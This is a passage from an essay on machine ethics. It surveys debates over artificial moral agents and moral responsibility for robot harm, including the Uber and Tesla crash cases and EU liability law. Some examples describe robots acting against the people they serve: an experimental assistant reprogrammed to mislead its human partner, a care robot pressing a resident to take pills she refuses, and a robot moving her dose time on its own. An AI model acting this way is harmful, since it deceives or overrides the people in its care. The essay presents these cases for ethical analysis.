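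Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a moral agent must act for the right reasons. They imagined a soldier who follows every rule of a just war but fights because he hates the people he kills. Something is still wrong with his conduct. An autonomous weapon does not kill for moral reasons either, so they thought its attacks would be objectionable however accurate they were.

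Robert Sparrow objected in 2007 that people cannot hold a machine responsible unless they can punish it, and that they cannot punish something that cannot suffer. In 2021 he added that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that someone's moral views carry weight partly because of the life they have led.

Machine ethicists partly answer the point about feelings. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say that emotions often lead people to behave badly, so a robot does better to follow a principle, as long as it can recognise feelings in others. The philosopher Erica Neely adds that Kant's ethics is meant to apply to every rational being, whether or not it feels anything. These replies suggest that a robot could reach the right verdict without feelings, but they don't address Véliz's claim that it would not understand the verdict.

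Sharkey reports a more sceptical view from Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, who think no test could reveal whether a computer is a moral agent. They say that people who build computational models want to use the term "moral agent" because it supports their approach, while people who study computers in society share Asaro's fear that using it distances developers and owners from their responsibilities. Their view goes too far as a general claim, because whether a machine can suffer is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. But for the robots on sale now, both sides mostly agree on the facts and disagree about whether to call the robots moral agents.

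Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?*, a blog post about Sharkey's paper, argues that a robot could do good without being good. It compares this to a chess program, which doesn't know that it is playing chess and has no wish to win, though it would be pedantic to deny that it plays. That seems right for most of what the medicine robot does, since a resident who gets her pill on time benefits whatever the robot's motive. The argument is less convincing when she wants somebody to care whether she takes it, or when a weapon is about to kill someone.

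### Whether anyone can write morality down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also discussed an argument that goes back through the philosopher John McDowell to Aristotle:

1. No set of rules captures good moral judgement. However carefully people write the rules, a case will turn up in which applying them mechanically gives the wrong answer.
2. A computer can only apply rules.
3. So a computer cannot exercise good moral judgement.

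The refused dose shows why the claim about rules is plausible. Suppose a designer tells the robot to accept a refusal unless the resident is confused. A clear-headed resident then refuses because a neighbour has wrongly told her that the pills are addictive, so the designer adds an exception for false beliefs. Another resident refuses because she thinks, rightly, that the pharmacy has sent the wrong tablets. The robot's records list them as correct, so it treats her belief as false and keeps pressing her to take them.

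Formosa and Ryan respond that nobody can write down how to play the board game Go like an expert, yet programs have learned to play it at that level. A learned model applies rules only in the sense that it carries out fixed arithmetic, and that arithmetic need not correspond to any principle a person could state. If arithmetic counts as a rule too, the objection may also apply to humans, since their brain cells presumably behave in regular ways as well.

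The argument is therefore strong against Arkin's governor or HERA, which apply principles that people wrote, and much weaker against systems that learn from examples. A robot constitution, with its written rules and learned interpreter, falls between them. Sharkey describes an early attempt to teach values without rules, in which Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison collected stories from online workers about fetching medicine. They rewarded a simulated agent for following the steps in the stories, and it learned to get the medicine legitimately instead of stealing it. But the experiment covered only one scenario, and people had chosen both the scenario and the rewards.

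Morality also differs from Go in having no agreed winning result, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out. A Go program can learn by playing millions of games and counting its wins, but engineers can only check a model's moral verdicts by comparing them with people's. If nobody can write a complete set of moral rules, engineers can't write a complete test of moral judgement either. A learned model might still judge well, but this gives good reason to doubt that engineers could certify it.

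### Inevitability and the prevention of harm

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject seven reasons for building artificial moral agents. They define these agents more narrowly than most builders do, as robots that reason morally without real-time human help and consider more than safety and security.

Some machine ethicists say robots with moral reasoning are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home has to be safe and reliable, but it isn't expected to reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller may be having a heart attack, but leaves the decision to the operator.

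The philosopher Fabio Fossa, replying in Poulsen and colleagues, points out that Corti only advises the operator, and that an emergency service automating the whole job would have to either automate its moral part or ignore it. Formosa and Ryan add that some jobs, such as emergency braking in a driverless car, leave no time to consult anyone. But Winfield sides with the critics. He wrote in 2019 that explicit ethical agents existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes, with none in real-world use, and for the same reason he thought the call for a moratorium premature.

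People who hand over an entire job to a robot also hand over the moral decisions in it. But they can still decide not to hand it over, so robots with moral reasoning are not inevitable, and even if they were, that wouldn't make them desirable.

The hope of preventing harm is a better reason to give robots moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that manufacturers already know how to deal with dangerous machines. They put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say engineers should build safe robots and call them safe, because calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

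Formosa and Ryan answer with three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

- A person comes to harm because the robot does nothing. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either.
- The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine.

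Even then, they want the robot to judge for itself only where asking a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Fossa's example is harder to dismiss than any involving a runaway vehicle. A very weak but clear-thinking patient decides to stop eating, and her care robot keeps feeding her. The robot never injures her, so it is working perfectly by the standard of physical safety.

These cases show that a robot's behaviour should reflect more than safety, but not that the robot has to do the reasoning. A designer could make the feeding robot stop whenever the patient tells it to, after nurses and patients had discussed the rule. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, thought in 2019 that such rules were enough for existing care robots.

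Formosa and Ryan's simplest example of a moral agent is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it cannot avoid a crash, steers towards the smaller number. They say it makes a utilitarian judgement. But a programmer could get the same behaviour from one fixed rule, so it is unclear what moral reasoning adds. Conscious Entities suggests that two instructions would cover almost every real case: avoid crashing, and if that is impossible, minimise the impact.

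### Complexity and public trust

Whether a robot needs its own moral reasoning therefore depends on whether it will face situations that its designers cannot settle beforehand. Machine ethicists argue that these situations will become more common as robots become too complex for engineers to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where such machines operate. The designers of AlphaGo, a Go program, could not foresee its moves, but it was harmless because it only played Go.

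Neely replies that nobody could confine a general-purpose robot that way. Rosas worries about a machine that learns about the whole world, including what hurts people, without learning that hurting them is bad. Winfield doubts that complexity is a special reason to build moral machines, since every robot is somewhat unpredictable in a world with people.

Neely's and Rosas's concerns are more pressing now that language models direct some robots. But moral reasoning doesn't make such a robot more predictable if the part that judges right and wrong is itself a language model. A robot instructed to stop and call a nurse is much easier to predict, though less useful if it keeps stopping.

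Poulsen proposes a compromise he calls limited moral freedom. His example is a powered wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed because her independence matters. If she is about to hit someone, the safety system locks her out of the controls. The robot can adapt to her values, but only in situations its designers have chosen, and safety always takes priority.

Another hope is that people would trust moral robots more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond that trust in the algorithm requires that people be able to inspect it, trust in the designers calls for a code of conduct, and trust in the way they develop robots calls for standards and certificates. None of these measures requires a robot that reasons morally. The two authors also see a contradiction in promoting such robots both because machines are unpredictable and because people will trust them.

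The Andersons say their robots act on a stated principle, which people can examine along with the cases it is based on. Winfield wants a resident to be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine, so she knows what to expect. He doubts any trust she developed would have much to do with the robot's ethics, and noted that nobody had tested the idea in the field.

### Misuse, better judgement and self-knowledge

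Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that if a moral robot were meant to refuse to take part in wrongdoing, it would often be unclear what counts as wrong. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start. They also ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine.

Neely considers misuse a poor reason for building moral robots, since people can misuse any heavy object. She thinks whether a robot should bring a man a glass of wine depends on the robot's purpose. If he has accepted it to look after his health, it should probably refuse. If its only job is to fetch things for him, it should bring the wine, just as a grabbing tool would. In palliative care, even a health robot might bring it. The Andersons would let the patient's doctor decide when the robot should call her. In all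 these cases, people make the most important decision when they decide the robot's purpose.

Some writers expect machines to be better moral reasoners than people, because machines don't tire and have no selfish instincts. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that "better" requires a standard of moral truth, and that philosophers dispute every account of how anyone could know one. The Andersons rely on cases where ethicists agree, and would not let machines act alone where ethicists disagree. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes the hard cases, where a better moral reasoner would be most useful.

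Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Poulsen compares this to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously, but say that it becomes a problem only if such machines are widespread and people hand over much of their moral work to them. A single laboratory robot would do no damage, but companies that sell care robots hope to sell many.

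The last reason is that building moral machines would help people understand morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it would reveal little about how humans reason, because emotion and irrelevant circumstances influence people's judgements and ethical theories leave these out. But programming a theory can expose its problems, as happened with the smart home that would not evacuate its residents. Winfield gives a similar reason for the research, which he regards as science more than product development. This benefit is no reason to oppose the moratorium, which would stop sales but let research continue.

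### How a helpful robot became a harmful one

An experiment also gave Winfield reason to be cautious about selling such robots. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two small humanoid robots play a guessing game. One robot played a human who had to choose between two spots on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other, its assistant, knew the answer and had a version of the consequence engine. The assistant predicted where the "human" was going and what would happen if the assistant did nothing, went to either spot itself, or pointed to either spot.

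Vanderelst and Winfield ran three experiments, changing only what the assistant valued:

- In the ethical version, it valued the human's success. When the human headed for the wrong spot, it waved its arms and pointed to the right one.
- In the competitive version, it valued only its own success, so it went to the correct spot whatever the human was doing.
- In the aggressive version, it valued the human's failure. It pointed to the wrong spot when the human was about to choose correctly, and did nothing when the human was already making a mistake.

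The three versions differed by a single line of code. The assistant needed the same knowledge and ability to predict the human in all of them, and Vanderelst and Winfield think this will be true of ethical robots generally. A care robot that knows what worries a resident can comfort her, but an unscrupulous manufacturer could use the same information to sell her things.

They considered a technical defence, in which a robot would check its ethical rules with a secure server and stop working if the check failed. They doubted that this would deter a determined hacker, or a designer who wanted an unethical robot. They concluded that engineers cannot prevent misuse by themselves, and that robots also need regulation backed by law, with people responsible for what robots do. For example, inspectors could check which outcomes a robot's software is set to favour, and courts could penalise a company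 that secretly changed them.

The experiments clearly demonstrate the risk but don't measure it. The robot assistant assumed that the human would always follow its advice, whereas a real person might soon ignore a robot that kept making her lose. A large learned model also has no single line of code that contains its values, although people can alter its training or instructions. People can also misuse robots that have no ethical software. Winfield argued in 2019 that ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because tampering with their rules is so dangerous, but nobody has compared how often robots with and without ethical software go wrong.

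### Keeping robots out of moral roles

Sharkey would avoid much of this problem by not giving robots jobs that require moral judgement. She means jobs in which somebody has to interpret a social situation as it develops and there is no single correct answer. Killing in war is the obvious example, but she also includes a robot teacher that decides which behaviour to punish, a robot that looks after children or older people, and a robot bartender that decides whom to stop serving. She is less worried about a medical program that gives advice based on information people have supplied, because it doesn't have to interpret a social situation.

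She rejects the suggestion that engineers should build moral machines and discover their limits through testing. She says that developers would rather show off a machine's strengths, and that we don't need a test to know that leaving children with an unfeeling robot nanny for long periods is a bad idea.

Her proposal works whether or not machines could ever become moral agents. Its weakness is that much of her evidence concerned the robots of 2017, when no system came close to having a moral vocabulary, a grasp of social norms and the ability to explain its decisions. Language models now discuss norms and give explanations fluently, but they are less reliable at understanding events in front of a camera, and her argument depends mainly on that.

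The Andersons make the practical objection that there are too few human carers. For someone who wants to stay at home, the alternative to a robot may be no help at all. This is a good argument for letting a robot fetch things, give reminders and call for help. It is a weaker argument for letting the robot overrule the person it cares for, since a shortage of carers doesn't make a robot better at judging whether people mean what they say.

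The philosopher Steve Torrance took a middle position in Philosophy Now in 2009. He distinguished moral producers, which have duties to others, from moral consumers, to which others have duties. Chickens may be moral consumers without being producers, because people should not be cruel to them but don't expect them to behave morally. A robot that feels nothing might be the reverse, with duties to people who have no duties to it.

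Torrance accepted that robots might never have genuine duties, but he thought people would still expect acceptable behaviour from robots in responsible jobs. Designers should therefore build in what he called paraethics, a working imitation of ethics. Each field would need its own guidelines, much as professions do, and manufacturers would have to apply them before mass production. With this approach, designers can decide how robots should behave without first settling whether robots are moral agents. But it offers little help with Sharkey's question of which jobs robots should not have, and a convincing imitation could lead a care home to give a robot more authority than it should have.

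The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Poulsen would confine a robot's moral choices to situations fixed in advance, and the Andersons would keep machines from acting alone where ethicists disagree. The critics accept robots in hospitals and care homes. The remaining disagreement is largely about cases like the refused dose, where the right response depends on the person and no nurse is in the room.

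### Evidence that could change minds

A field trial could help with those cases. Researchers might place the same medicine robot in many care homes and randomly assign each home one of three versions. The first version would follow fixed rules that designers had agreed with staff and residents, the second would use an ethical layer to weigh each refusal, and the third would refer every refusal to a nurse. Over several months, they would count harmful missed doses, refusals the robot wrongly challenged, needless calls to staff, and attempts to trick or tamper with the software.

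If the ethical layer led to clearly less harm than the fixed rules, van Wynsberghe and Robbins could no longer claim that moral reasoning adds no important function. If it made no difference, or made robots easier to misuse, its supporters would have little reason to prefer it to careful design. Sharkey would probably want to see how the robots handled social situations their designers had not expected. No result would answer the objections of Véliz or of Purves and his colleagues, because they object to what a machine is, however well it performs.

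No such data existed in 2019, when Winfield was still describing laboratory prototypes. Poulsen had tested a care robot that adapted to its users' values in a study with 102 participants, but he reported whether it was acceptable and usable, not whether it prevented harm. Google DeepMind later compared robot constitutions on a benchmark rather than in homes. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz complained in 2017 that much research on people and robots consisted of short, one-to-one encounters, and they called for longer studies in realistic settings. A short study can't show whether a resident who likes a robot's tact on its first visit will be tired of it by the third month.

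## Who answers for the harm a robot does

Ethical policy that binds makers and users works only if people can fairly hold one of them to account when a robot hurts someone. Suppose the medicine robot learns that a resident argues less in the evening, so it moves her morning reminder to seven at night. She needs the drug during the day and ends up in hospital. Nobody told the robot to change the time or noticed that it had. Some philosophers would call this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

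### The argument for a gap

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people normally divide the blame for a machine. The manual tells the owner what the machine will do, and an owner who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement:

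1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that goes on learning after its sale changes the rules it acts on, in response to people and places its maker never sees.
3. Neither the maker nor the owner can then predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
4. So it is unjust to blame either of them for what it does.

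One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO, which discovers that galloping saves its battery, starts to gallop, and runs into a small child. Another is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a bad result doesn't necessarily mean its engineers were careless. Matthias didn't think society could realistically give up such machines. He also thought human supervision was often impossible, as with a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no pathologist.

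The argument is weakest where it infers that makers are blameless because a robot's behaviour is unpredictable. People blame a driver who overtakes on a blind bend for taking the risk, even though he doesn't know whether a car is coming. The maker of the robot dog may also know that a machine free to change its gait will sometimes hit things, without knowing when. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors, but people rarely have better knowledge when they take risks. He conceded in a footnote that a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, which already closes part of the responsibility gap.

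Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He held that a war cannot be just unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, with no malfunction and no mistake in its orders. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and blaming them for its later choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who launched it accepted a risk, like an officer who fires artillery that may land off target, but Sparrow thought this comparison became less fair the more the weapon chose for itself. He also rejected blaming the aircraft, because he thought nobody could punish a machine. He concluded that using such a weapon would be unfair either to its victims or to the officer.

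Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. The responsibility gap he describes arises only when a weapon acts on something like reasons of its own, so it probably doesn't apply to a drone that attacks any vehicle of a certain shape.

He also compared such weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control fully and too immature to bear the blame themselves. This comparison may weaken his argument. Using children under 15 to fight is a war crime, and in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of it. Lubanga's lack of control over each child hardly excused arming them. But the court convicted him of using the children, not of every killing they carried out, so a victim's family could still say that nobody had answered for their relative's death.

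### Replies to the argument

One reply traces blame back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, somebody chose to let the medicine robot move doses without asking a nurse. This reply works whenever the earlier choice was careless, but it helps less if the maker tested the robot thoroughly and had good reason to think the function was safe.

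In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of machine. After an accident, people do more than work out who controlled what. The care home's manager can explain to the family what happened, apologise and switch off the function, even if she could not have foreseen the harm. Matthias could answer that she has behaved well but deserves no blame, which would still support his conclusion. The disagreement may make little practical difference, though, if the family mainly wants an explanation and some assurance that the harm won't happen again.

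Kiener (2025) thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly replies to Sparrow that members of the military chain of command already share responsibility. Both views are plausible, since modern robots have many makers and several people usually approve their use. But people who share responsibility can also pass it to each other, and someone may end up with it just because they were nearest the machine.

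In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. Sometimes every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has two patients and one ventilator. If a machine chooses, no doctor has to carry the guilt. This is humane in some ways, but it also gives a hospital a reason to automate the decisions it would least like to defend, which is the evasion Asaro feared.

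Lawyers also reply that somebody can owe compensation without being to blame. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for a bite even if the keeper was careful, and make employers pay for their employees' mistakes. This gets money to victims and gives whoever pays a reason to prevent the next accident. It would serve the family of the child hit by the robot dog fairly well, but it does much less for the families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, who want to know who decided on the killing and why.

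### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), they run as follows:

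- About 6 seconds before the impact, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the centre console.
- At 5.6 seconds, the software detected Herzberg. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never correctly predicted her path.
- At 1.2 seconds, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's design didn't allow emergency braking merely to soften a crash that the car could no longer avoid, and relied on the driver to act.
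- At about 1 second, Vasquez looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had not done enough to recognise or counter this risk. It rarely checked the cameras that showed what its drivers were doing. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

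The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing to the crash, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while drugs impaired her judgement. But the NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and American law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county's attorney. That attorney wrote in a letter (Polk, 2019) that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to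 the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said it was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If they were right, Uber deserves more of the blame, though she still wasn't watching the road. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to react instantly. That is a good question about the last 1.2 seconds, but she had been looking down for several seconds before that.

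The crash was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Uber expected its experimental software to have limits of this kind, which is why it put a driver in the car, and people had made all the important decisions beforehand. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The description is only partly fair, because Vasquez did neglect her job. But she had no say over the software, the brakes or the removal of the second driver, and no court publicly examined the decisions of those who did.

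### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame more openly. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

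Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which the company said overrode Autopilot. Blaming the driver had worked before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash readily cleared Tesla in a case where the driver had been drinking. But the victims in Key Largo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on the system.

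In *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, Stempel (2025) reported the ruling that sent the case to trial. Judge Beth Bloom held that McGee's admitting he drove unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She let the claim about inadequate warnings proceed, partly because owners might struggle to find the risks in a manual displayed on the car's touchscreen. She threw out the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

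In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). It put the other 67% on McGee, who was not a defendant because he had already settled. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's third came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that jurors thought Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive.

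Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that its lawyers were still urging the appeals court in November to throw out the award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. They want the court at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say is the limit in Florida law. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the victims' losses, but the $200 million in punitive damages would already be within it if it were based on their full losses.

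A manufacturers' association argues that the $243 million verdict against Tesla punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Each group has an obvious interest in its position. It is foreseeable that drivers will stop paying attention when a system does most of the driving, so it seems reasonable to expect the maker to design for that. It is harder to say how much Tesla should pay for failing to do so.

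The two American cases ended differently partly because they involved different kinds of law. Prosecutors in Arizona had to decide whom to charge with a crime, and the civil claim against Uber ended in a settlement. The Florida jurors could divide responsibility by percentage without deciding whether the car was any kind of agent.

### What the European Parliament asked for in 2017

The European Parliament considered robots more generally in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017, which it passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. People often say that it voted to make robots legal persons. The text is much more cautious. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several possible ways of dealing with damage, including:

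- compulsory insurance, as for cars
- a compensation fund for damage that insurance doesn't cover
- limited liability for makers, owners and users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance
- a register that links each robot to its fund
- electronic personhood, a legal status under which some robots would themselves bear liability.

In a resolution on robotics, the European Parliament stated that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It suggested electronic personhood only "in the long run", for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. It also treated Asimov's laws as addressed to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can turn the laws into machine code.

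Parliament's view of learning robots was nearly the opposite of Matthias's. It thought that the longer somebody had trained a robot, and the more the robot could learn or do by itself, the greater the trainer's responsibility should be. But it added that courts should not confuse skills a robot gains from training with skills it learns by itself. That distinction would be hard to apply to the medicine robot, which changed the reminder by itself but used a learning method its maker had chosen.

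An annex to the resolution contains a charter on robotics, with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Engineers should act in people's interests, avoid harm and be accountable for the effects of their work on society, health and the environment. Designers should include an obvious way to switch a robot off and tools that let people trace its behaviour. Users may not modify a robot to work as a weapon. The rule on tracing is the most useful for accountability, because without a record the care home might never learn that the robot had moved the dose.

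Electronic personhood has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons even though they have no feelings. Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot suffer matters for punishment, but a robot that cannot suffer could still have an insurance policy that pays its victims. Somebody has to put in the money, though. If the robot's fund is too small and the law protects its maker from further claims, the victim bears the rest of the loss, and the maker has less reason to be careful.

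In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed electronic personhood for robots in an open letter to the Commission. They said that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and rested on a false belief that liability for damage would otherwise be impossible to prove. They also argued that a status like a human being's would give robots rights such as dignity and citizenship, and that companies and trusts, the other legal models they considered, need people to direct them. The objection about rights has little force against a status limited to paying damages. The objection about companies and trusts is stronger, because even with electronic personhood, someone would still have to find the humans in charge of the robot.

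The Commission never proposed legal personality for robots. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that robots didn't need it, because existing persons or bodies could answer for the harm. In October 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. It gave up on the directive in 2025 when agreement seemed unlikely.

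### The revised Product Liability Directive

In October 2024, the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive. Like its 1985 predecessor, it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, but it adapts that principle to machines that run on software.

| | 1985 directive | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Unclear whether it is a product by itself | A product, including AI systems, unless it is free, open-source and supplied outside any business |
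| Defects that appear after sale | The maker can usually escape liability | The maker stays liable for software, updates and missing safety updates within its control |
| Proof | The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them | The same, but courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and must sometimes presume a defect or a link |
| Losses | Death, injury, and damage above €500 to private property | Also medically recognised psychological harm and lost private data, with no minimum for property |

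A court must presume that a product was defective if the maker withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the product is very complex and a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove her case despite the disclosed evidence, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

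The resident whose dose time changed would therefore have a reasonable claim. She could ask for the robot's logs, and the company would no longer automatically benefit if they were unintelligible. The maker also could not avoid liability by arguing that the robot learned the new time after the sale. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The maker could still avoid liability by proving that no existing scientific or technical knowledge could have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

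The directive would also have produced a different result in the Key Largo case. If a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims their full losses even though McGee was also at fault, and it could then try to recover some of the money from him. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The directive doesn't cover every harm. Matthias's executive could not claim for a missed meeting, because the directive excludes purely financial loss, and a resident who became lonely after a robot replaced her visitors could claim only if her distress amounted to a medical condition. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. In December 2026 the old rules therefore still cover almost every robot in a European home, and no court has yet tested the new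 presumptions.

### Whether the gap is moral or legal

The Tempe and Florida crashes are easy cases for Matthias's critics, because each car had a driver and both companies had made questionable decisions long before the crash. His argument depends on cases where a robot hurts someone even though its makers tested it carefully, warned buyers honestly and limited what it could learn. That will sometimes happen, and then nobody deserves blame. But the same is true when a tree that its owner has properly inspected falls on a passer-by, and few people think that morality has failed in that case. The gap in moral responsibility is real but narrow, and a careless company should not be able to use it to escape blame.

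The legal gap over compensation has mostly been about proof and money, and legislators can close it by deciding who pays. Criminal law is more difficult because courts usually need to find intention or serious carelessness in a particular defendant, and carelessness in a large organisation can be spread across so many people that none of them seems guilty enough. One remedy is to name the responsible person in advance, such as the executive who approves the removal of a second safety driver or the officer who authorises an autonomous weapon. Sparrow feared that this would punish officers for things they could not control. His objection is much weaker if the officer knew the risks, accepted the duty and had the power to refuse to launch.

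## Whether there should be one consistent approach

American courts handled the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo very differently, and the EU's revised liability law would have produced another result again. That makes one consistent approach sound attractive, but people who ask for consistency may want any of four things:

- **Consistent verdicts.** One robot treats like cases alike. If it accepts a resident's refusal on Monday, it accepts the same refusal on Tuesday.
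- **Rules that fit together.** The duties of makers and users and the behaviour of the machine don't contradict each other or leave gaps.
- **One standard for civilian and military robots.** An army's robot has to be as safe and accountable as a hospital's.
- **Shared rules between countries.** A robot that is legal in Seoul is legal in Turin, on the same conditions.

Someone can want each robot to behave consistently without wanting all robots to follow the same rules. For example, a care robot in Osaka and another in Turin could each be consistent while following different rules about when to call the family.

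### Like cases, like verdicts

Fairness is the main reason to want consistent decisions. If two residents refuse the same drug for the same reason and the robot reports only one of them, the reported resident can fairly complain, even if either response would have been acceptable by itself. Consistency also lets staff predict what the robot will do, and an inspector learns little from testing a robot that may behave differently tomorrow.

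*Goodness behind a wheel* suggests that automated vehicles could meet ethical goals more consistently than human drivers, because they react faster and process more data. That is plausible for decisions such as how much distance to keep from cyclists, since software doesn't get tired or angry. It is less certain for a robot directed by a language model, because rewording a request can change the model's answer.

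Engineers can test a robot's consistency by repeating a case and changing one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the resident's name. The discrimination that Hundt and colleagues found in language models was partly a failure of consistency. But somebody has to decide which details matter. A resident's age may affect how dangerous a missed dose is, even if it has no bearing on her right to refuse it. If she has asked the robot to nag her, her refusal is not quite the same as that of a neighbour who hasn't.

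Consistency is worth having only if a robot's decisions are acceptable, because a robot that overrides every refusal is also consistent.

### Rules for makers, machines and users

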